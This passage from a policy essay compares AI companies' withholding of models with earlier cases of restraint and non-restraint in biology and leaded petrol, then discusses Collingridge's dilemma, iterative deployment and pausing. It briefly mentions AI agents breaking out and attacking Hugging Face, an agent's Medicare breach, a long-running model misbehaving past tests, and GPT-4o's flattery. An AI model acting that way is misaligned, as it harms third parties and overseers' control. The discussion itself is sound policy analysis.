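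| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 9 months | Two students published a copy after 6 months |
| Mythos | Anthropic | Under 3 months until a public version with safeguards | OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 |
| Fable 5 | The US government | 19 days | Rivals kept selling their models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Never released, but a successor followed in about 7 weeks | Anthropic kept its models on sale |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | No end date | Nobody outside can tell |

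A single company can act quickly and knows its own model best, but its restraint matters only while nobody else can build a comparable model. OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 lasted about six months, and matching the model cost about $50,000. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos achieved more because the model was ahead of its rivals and the partners given access had flaws to repair.

Two or more companies can hold back for longer. Google and Facebook did so without any agreement, because both had reputations and advertising businesses to protect. Their restraint failed when a newcomer with neither came along. The same could happen with the cryptographic findings, because an agreement between the two companies that made them wouldn't bind a third that makes the same discoveries next year.

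Only a government can force a company to stop when it doesn't want to. Jackson thinks that governments should decide whether each powerful model is safe enough to release, because the companies have every reason to behave recklessly and OpenAI's good decision in September didn't guarantee that its next one would be good. He is right about the incentives. But when the US government made such a decision in June, it explained its decision less fully than OpenAI explained shelving Astra, and it stopped one company while others sold models that could apparently do the same thing. Jackson wants a regulatory framework for such decisions, and Anthropic asked for something similar in its protest.

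A government that can stop a model may be no more cautious than the company that made it. The week OpenAI paused its training, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After the cryptographic scare, the director of national intelligence relied mainly on the companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to in the White House accord.

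## Have other fields ever settled the rules first?

AI companies have held back models only after building them. Biologists have sometimes stopped earlier. In 1974 they put off two kinds of genetic experiment that they had the tools to do. In 2024 a group that included people who had hoped to create mirror life, a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet, said that nobody should create it. Other cases fit Oppenheimer's remark more closely. Virologists argued about a more contagious bird flu after they had made it. A Chinese researcher edited the genes of babies even though his field had agreed that nobody should do so yet. General Motors had been selling leaded petrol for over a year and a half when the deaths of refinery workers started a public argument about it.

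### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria that take in this recombinant DNA copy it whenever they divide. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the experiment in 1971 after colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out.

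Other researchers took the same worry to the National Academy of Sciences in 1973, and Berg later chaired a committee on it. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists to think hard before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have guidelines drawn up, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

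They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile experiments because of it.

Oppenheimer's remark partly fits this case. The technique already worked, and two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped use it to put toad DNA into bacteria. But the argument came while several groups were planning new experiments, and before the ones that worried people most had been done. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, and calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares it to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. The biologists gave up more than the physicists had, because Szilard wanted to hide results but never proposed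 stopping the experiments.

In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast (counts range from 134 to 150). Journalists also came, as did scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The meeting replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. For the riskier ones, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

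The estimates of danger were mostly guesses. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the meeting as exciting and confusing. Kourilsky asked how anyone could learn the real risk without doing experiments that carried some risk themselves. Graded precautions were a practical answer because they let researchers do the safer experiments, learn from them and revise the rules. NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

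Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA. As with GPT-2, that could mean that the caution worked or that there was little to fear. When asked in 1977 whether he would do it again, Berg said that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would answer now, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, when it put forward a policy covering all biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

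#### What Asilomar left out

The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided what the meeting would discuss. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), complained that the organisers excluded the genetic alteration of people and possible abuses of the research. He thought the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The biologist Matthew Cobb makes a similar complaint about weapons. According to the newsletter Biosafety Now, the organisers deliberately took them off the agenda.

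One of the few non-scientists at the Asilomar meeting agrees with the critics about what happened but draws a different lesson. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he recalls bringing many of the leaders back 25 years later. They agreed the meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had limited the questions to safety.

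Both can be right. The participants at Asilomar agreed on laboratory precautions in a few days, but they could not have agreed on human genetic engineering in that time. The omitted subjects still mattered. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make weapons with the new techniques, and no precaution agreed at Asilomar could have affected it.

The biologists also acted just in time. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. If the scientists had waited another five years, they would have been arguing with an industry in which some of them owned shares.

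### Bird flu

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that passed between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that Yoshihiro Kawaoka had got similar results, and that the US government had funded both projects.

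Fouchier called the experiment "stupid" and its product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. After introducing a few mutations, his team had simply passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it adapted. The method was not technically sweet, but the team wanted the answer, because if H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, governments needed to prepare for a pandemic.

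The public argument started when the papers were already with the journals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how a government advisory board first recommended publishing them without the details that someone could misuse. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. The board could only advise, and the virus would exist whether or not the journals published the papers.

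In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science and Security* lists signatories from nine countries and territories, including China, so the pause covered much of the field. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams already had their results. The signatories ended the pause themselves in January 2013, a month before the US government published its new rules for funding the work.

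The government could have had rules much sooner. The same advisory board had recommended in 2007 that funders review research that others could misuse to cause harm, but officials didn't adopt the idea until March 2012, within weeks of the fight over the papers. Epstein thinks the policy would have caught the ferret experiments if it had been in place when the researchers proposed them.

#### Pauses and bans

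The next halt followed accidents in 2014 that did not involve enhanced viruses. American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 affected projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

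The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects one at a time. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects reviewed under it. The low number could mean either that very little research of this kind was going on or that the definition of what needed review was too narrow.

Epstein thinks it was especially important that, from 2013, officials could fund the creation of an enhanced flu virus only if nature could also have produced it. Otherwise researchers would be protecting the world against a disease that could arise only from their own laboratory. He regrets that the 2024 policy dropped this requirement.

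In July 2026 the US government went from reviewing such work to refusing to pay for it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research that could have serious consequences for society by, for example, making a biological agent more contagious or better at evading vaccines. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, and it mostly exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents.

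Even some supporters of tighter control are unhappy with the policy. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says it would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training than prohibit the work.

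This ban came 15 years after the ferret studies, and scientists still disagree about which experiments it covers. Debating the rules after a real experiment had been done didn't make them clearer.

### Heritable gene editing

Biologists did argue first about altering genes that children would pass on. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made this look practical by 2015. That April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, chaired its organising committee. The committee said laboratory research could continue, but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

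In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the public learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that were now twin girls, trying to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. So the editing had exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit.

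Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised his own money, forged ethical approval and avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two of his colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born.

At the Hong Kong summit, Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". It's hard to disagree, since several American scientists had known about He's plans and none of them raised a public alarm. Unlike Asilomar's statement, the 2015 statement also had no funder to enforce it. NIH could withhold a biologist's grant, but the summit had no money to withhold from a scientist who was funding himself. China's 2003 guidelines were against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no clear penalty.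 China has since made it a crime.

Nearly everyone else did follow the rule. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, and the Russian health ministry called that premature. Without the earlier agreement, He Jiankui's announcement might have started a race, and he might not have been prosecuted. But the agreement held in gene editing after one defector harmed three children and perhaps their descendants, and a similar agreement might be useless in a field where one defector could start a pandemic.

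### Leaded petrol

Early car engines "knocked" when some of the fuel exploded too soon, which wasted power and damaged the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding less than one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. The additive was cheap and suited existing engines. Alcohol worked too, but needed much larger amounts, and General Motors couldn't patent it.

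Leaded petrol was a technically sweet invention, and people objected to it before it went on sale. Lead had been known to be poisonous since antiquity. In 1922 public health scientists warned the government, and the Surgeon General asked about the danger. Midgley answered that the company had thought seriously about it and expected streets to be nearly free of lead, though it had no experimental data. The first customers bought leaded petrol in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

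In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey where the additive was being made. Some hallucinated so violently that hospital staff put them in straitjackets. People had already died at other plants. New York City and several other places banned sales. Midgley, who had taken a long break the year before to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show it was safe.

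The company that sold the lead additive for petrol, which General Motors and Standard Oil owned jointly, suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a one-day conference on 20 May 1925. A company executive called the additive an apparent "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and would own a car that needed it, before the government noticed.

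A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for banning the fuel if companies handled it carefully. It also asked for further research at public expense, because it knew seven months was too short to reveal slow poisoning. Sales resumed in 1926. The government didn't pay for the research, so scientists working for the industry did most of it for the next four decades.

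Henderson was right. The United States began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cars needed to meet new pollution limits. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. By then people had been burning it for 98 years, and it had damaged the brains of children on every inhabited continent.

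The excuse that somebody else would have done it was weak here, because General Motors controlled the patent and could have waited five years for a proper study without losing the additive to a rival. But it wanted to sell more powerful cars than Ford's and to earn income from the patent before it expired. The 1925 conference did make factories safer, but the committee put the burden of proof on those who feared the fuel and left its sellers to gather most of the future evidence.

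### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the building blocks of its proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

Such a bacterium might be extremely dangerous, because immune systems recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* explains that antibodies and antibiotics might not work on it, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Many mirror bacteria would starve because their food would have the wrong handedness. But some bacteria live on substances with no handedness, such as carbon dioxide, and mirror versions of these bacteria could spread through soil, crops, animals and people.

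In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues) warned against making mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Two of its 38 signatories, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the signatories included people who had shared a $3 million American government grant in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

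Mirror life is the best counterexample to Oppenheimer's remark. Scientists in the field had an attractive problem and public money to work on it, and some of them gave it up before it worked. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away, so these scientists, who might not have lived to finish it, gave up less than a company does when it shelves a finished product. But distance can't fully explain their decision, because in 2015 Hinton thought true AI was even further off, and he kept working on it despite his gloom about it.

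#### What has been agreed

The warning has spread quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a German government advisory committee reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings. It also reports that meetings at Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought in hundreds more supporters. The Asilomar statement has an exception for future research that "convincingly demonstrates" that mirror life would pose no severe risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while the British research funding agency only listed mirror biology in its guidance on research open to misuse.

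The American policy of July 2026 went furthest. In a footnote, it counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. But Huxiu reported that no government had made creating them illegal as of September. Some of the scientists who gave the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint isn't enough, because it would not stop a determined attacker once the technology existed.

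They have also not agreed on where to stop. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that studies mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Mirror proteins last longer in the body, so they could make good drugs. The steps in between are harder to judge, and the most disputed is a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. It would let drug makers produce mirror proteins much more easily, but it would also give anyone building a mirror cell the most difficult component. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of a mirror organism, so that a small breach does no harm. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made the ribosome, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

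Meanwhile, researchers are still making components of mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. No group is known to be trying to build a whole mirror organism.

The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger, pointing to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He says that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a worse threat. If he is right, the world has given up an interesting experiment unnecessarily. That loss would be small compared with the one Adamala and colleagues fear, so the ban seems sensible even if Perrin is probably right. Researchers can still test his claims on mirror molecules without making a bacterium.

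### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Five cases are few, and researchers have tried to collect more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The definition usefully excludes a company that abandons a product for fear of lawsuits, since that company is only protecting itself.

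*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three of the project's case studies: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Countries built hundreds of nuclear reactors before many of them lost interest, so the argument over whether to use nuclear power mostly came late. In geoengineering, the argument has come before any large-scale use. Restraint isn't good in itself, and with challenge trials it may have led to deaths, because a trial early in the Covid pandemic might have shown sooner which vaccines worked.

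The size of the temptation is also hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Even if that estimate is right, most of the benefit would go to the world as a whole. A government that refrains from cooling the planet doesn't face the same temptation as a company that refrains from selling a product, because nobody was going to pay the government trillions of dollars.

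In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. In an online comment, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis (Maas).

It is harder to tell restraint from failure in the longer list. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars, and some historians have blamed the idea that petrol cars were more manly. But batteries were also poor until recently. If people dropped a technology because it worked badly or cost too much, that is no evidence that they could drop one that works and makes money. If only a quarter of Maas's candidates were real cases of restraint, he would still have 40, enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can.

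Both projects collect cases where people held back, so their lists exclude leaded petrol and the thousands of ordinary products that companies sold without much argument. The lists show that restraint is possible and may suggest how to achieve it, but they can't show how often it happens. To estimate that, somebody would have to select technologies that looked both tempting and dangerous at a given date, before knowing what became of them, and follow them all.

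### What went with arguing first

The five cases have a milder version of the same problem, as people remember them because they were dramatic. But they do include failures as well as successes.

| Case | Who paid | How many could do it | How visible the work was | When profit was expected | Was the feared harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Mostly governments | A few laboratories, soon many more | Scientists published it | Within a few years | Not if altered bacteria spread |
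| Bird flu (2011) | The US government | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | Funders knew; the public heard afterwards | None from the virus itself | Not if a pandemic began |
| Gene editing (2018) | He Jiankui, by the official account | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Secret until after the birth | Possible but uncertain | Not for the children |
| Leaded petrol (1923) | General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont | One group that controlled the patent | The sale was public, the slow poisoning wasn't | At once | The fuel could change, but brain damage was permanent |
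| Mirror life (2024) | Governments | Nobody yet | Grants and papers were public | None from the organism | Probably not |

People feared irreversible harm in all five cases, so that fear doesn't explain why some turned out better than others. The number of people involved doesn't explain it either. Leaded petrol had the fewest people who could do the work, which should have made agreement easiest, yet it turned out worst. A small group can stop easily if it wants to, but General Motors and its partners didn't want to.

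Funding better explains why some fields settled the rules first. In the two cases where the argument came earliest, governments were paying for the work and nobody had a product to sell. A public funder can also make rules that scientists have agreed on a condition of its grants, as NIH did in 1976, but nobody had similar power over He Jiankui or General Motors.

Bird flu is harder to explain, because the research had public money, a small field and no profit, yet the argument still came late. The difference may be that flu researchers couldn't give up the dangerous part of their work and keep the useful part. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could become contagious, and the surest way to find out was to make it contagious. Berg and his colleagues deferred two types of experiment but could carry on with many others, and chemists can make mirror drugs without making mirror bacteria. People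 seem to argue earlier when holding back means giving up only part of what they want, although five cases are too few to put much weight on this pattern.

AI looks most like leaded petrol in its finances. Private companies fund it, earn revenue from each model as soon as they release it, and do much of the safety research themselves. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, which should make agreement easier, but others tend to catch up within months. General Motors had a patent to protect it from competitors, and no frontier lab has protection as strong.

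Anyone can try a released AI model, but outsiders can't see internal use, which makes it closer to He Jiankui's laboratory than to a published experiment. Unlike He, the developer may not know what is happening either, as OpenAI didn't during the attack on Hugging Face.

AI companies have one advantage over all five cases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within days of launching it. Nobody could have recalled an escaped flu virus or the lead in a child's blood. But the advantage lasts only while the company doesn't let others download the model, because it can't get those copies back.

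The useful and dangerous parts of AI are harder to separate than those of mirror biology. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people repairing them and the people exploiting them. This is closer to Fouchier's problem than to Oehm's. Companies can partly separate the useful from the dangerous by choosing who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

In January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute brought many AI researchers to Asilomar, the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis endorsed the list. But the biologists of 1975 had named particular experiments, which the AI principles did not. Most of the biologists also depended on a funder that could refuse to pay for those experiments, while the money for AI was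 soon coming from investors who wanted the work to go faster.

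## Can rules be written before anyone has seen the technology work?

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 could hardly have been as specific as the biologists, who already had the technique they were worried about. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and a detailed rule would probably have been aimed at the wrong danger. OpenAI did something similar two years later when it held back GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, whereas its worst failures of 2026 were agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

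The main argument for building first, and often for releasing first, is that people write poor rules for a machine nobody has seen and better ones once it has failed in a few small ways. Waiting also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for slower AI development, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. If companies keep improving their models in private, the public also gets a bigger shock when it finally uses one.

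### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma of control is that while a technology is young, people can usually change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today the damage is easy to see, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

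Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, lose little in the meantime, and can reverse it at little expense. Genus and Stirling collect his more practical advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He wanted people to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. When nobody knew what correcting a mistake would cost, he preferred the option with the lowest fixed costs, because abandoning it would lose less. He had studied nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, and found that long lead times, heavy spending and specialised infrastructure made mistakes hard to correct. A frontier lab's data centres have much in common with these projects.

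By Collingridge's standard, leaded petrol was about the worst sort of mistake, while OpenAI's GPT-4o update was a good sort, because users noticed it within days and the company still had the previous version.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge thought such predictions impossible early on. But Croy points out that in 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution either. He argues that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car much better than their great-grandparents could predict those of the petrol car. He thinks developers should pursue some designs that are easy to correct, but that not every design has to be.

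The dilemma also leaves out a common situation, in which people know enough to act and could still do so easily, but don't. Croy lists lead in petrol among the things nobody could have anticipated in 1908, which is fair because lead had not yet been added to petrol. But many experts were warning about the additive by 1925, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, and most drivers could still have managed without it then. For most of the next half century, the main obstacle was that nobody had both the duty and the power to act on the warnings.

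### OpenAI's case for releasing early

Iterative deployment looks like a way around the dilemma because it replaces one large decision with many small ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, describes how the company changed its mind in favor of this approach. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak models with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI explains its handling of GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems, so the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the present one. OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" on this view, because the company learns how people misuse its models and everyone else has time to adapt.

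Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that the post pushes OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage has a point about the history, since the staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment. On his reading, the company now needed more evidence of danger before it would delay a release.

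OpenAI had better evidence for its policy by the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods. When a limited number of staff used it under supervision, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. Then it restored limited access. The case supports the company's conclusion that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

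But the lesson came from closely monitored use by a few employees, so it is weak evidence for giving a model to hundreds of millions of people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were also in internal use, but without such monitoring.

After that summer OpenAI moved some of its checks earlier. On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. That month OpenAI also promised to support international work on deciding when development should slow down or stop. The company still expects to learn as it goes, but it no longer treats release as the main point at which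 to be cautious.

### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and they weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

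He is largely right about laboratory research. Nobody in 2023 could have studied how 1,200 agents pass messages to one another. Also, if the public and the industry will accept only one long pause, 2026 is a better year for it than 2023 was.

A pause still has other uses. The 2023 letter called for laboratories to spend the time agreeing on shared safety protocols and working with governments on regulation, and neither task needed a model that could hack. A government could have decided in 2023 whom a company must tell when its system breaks into somebody else's. Such a rule would have helped Australia three years later. Amodei says that slowing down now would give society time for public deliberation. A pause in 2023 would have done so too, although six months is short and people would mostly have discussed chatbots.

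His argument also has no natural stopping point. Next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's, so somebody can always say that it is too soon to stop and study. Amodei stops in 2026 because he sees AI speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. Those reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about danger. If nobody ever makes such a judgement, people will think action premature until it is too late, as Szilard predicted about the bomb.

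### Who pays for the lessons

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "must test systems in the real world". Critics reply that this makes users test subjects without their consent. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the risks beforehand, and an ethics committee has to approve the trial. People who opened ChatGPT in April 2025 didn't know that OpenAI had changed the model. A defender can say that every new product is partly an experiment on its buyers, and that most ChatGPT users would choose to carry on. That is a fair answer for users, but not for the women whose photographs other people gave to Grok, or for Hugging Face, because they weren't using the product and couldn't opt out.

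Early release also makes later correction harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, explains that a technology's effects become clear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social life. People therefore come to depend on the technology through the same process that reveals its harms. Each release can be easy to correct even as the series becomes steadily harder to reverse. OpenAI could withdraw one version of GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody could withdraw chatbots that quickly, now that businesses depend on them and shareholders have paid for their growth.

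Genus and Stirling add two more of Collingridge's worries. When competitors all take the same future for granted, they try to reach it faster and stop exploring alternatives. Experts who depend on an industry also tend to be too optimistic about its products. In the 1930s, Robert Kehoe so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings set the limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Much of the evidence on the safety of frontier models likewise comes from the companies that sell them.

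The most serious objection is that trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. OpenAI accepts that some failures could do irrecoverable damage to humanity, and says it may limit a very dangerous model to trusted users or release only the tools the model produces. It also admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Iterative deployment depends on each model being only slightly more dangerous than the last. But capabilities can improve smoothly and still cross an important line between one model and the next, such as from helping a hacker to carrying out attacks without one.

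### Slow institutions and neglected defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason for doubting that everything depends on stopping models in time. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who treat such a delay as the end of the discussion, and would go on to ask whether drugs could be tested faster.

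If they are right, mistakes will stay easy to correct for longer than one might expect from the frequent release of new models. Regulators would have time to watch hospitals or schools adopt AI and to write rules as problems appeared.

The argument is more convincing about benefits than about harms, because criminals don't need the cooperation of the many institutions involved in a new medicine. Grok's users made millions of sexualised pictures in 11 days. Some organisations also adopt AI quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, the systems that a country can't function without, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

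Kapoor and colleagues would probably say that warning supports their other main point, that alignment is only one of several defences. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on every developer behaving well.

Resilience suits Collingridge's problem because it requires less prediction. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a flood has knocked out its computers. Giving Mythos to software defenders before the public got it also built resilience, because they could repair flaws before they knew who might attack. But repairs take time, so building resilience often requires delaying a release. Resilience also can't help with a harm from which nobody would recover.

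### Which failures did people see coming?

Many of AI companies' best-known failures did not come as surprises, which weakens any appeal the companies might make to Collingridge's dilemma. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a medical failure that did come as a surprise. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

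| Failure | Did anyone foresee it? |
|---|---|
| Galactica's invented references | Yes: Meta warned users that language models make things up |
| Bing's rudeness and threats | Largely: people trying an earlier version in India had complained |
| Bard's bad answers | Yes: Google's own reviewers said it wasn't ready |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes: OpenAI had discussed the risk but didn't test for it |
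| Grok's undressed pictures | Yes: a reporter had shown months earlier what xAI's tools would do |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Partly: OpenAI had seen agents get out, but not hundreds of them cooperating |
| The Medicare breach | Apparently not: the agent had an ordinary research task |
| The long-running model's misbehaviour | Not in detail: OpenAI's tests had missed it |
| Epic's missed sepsis cases | Not by Epic's own checks |

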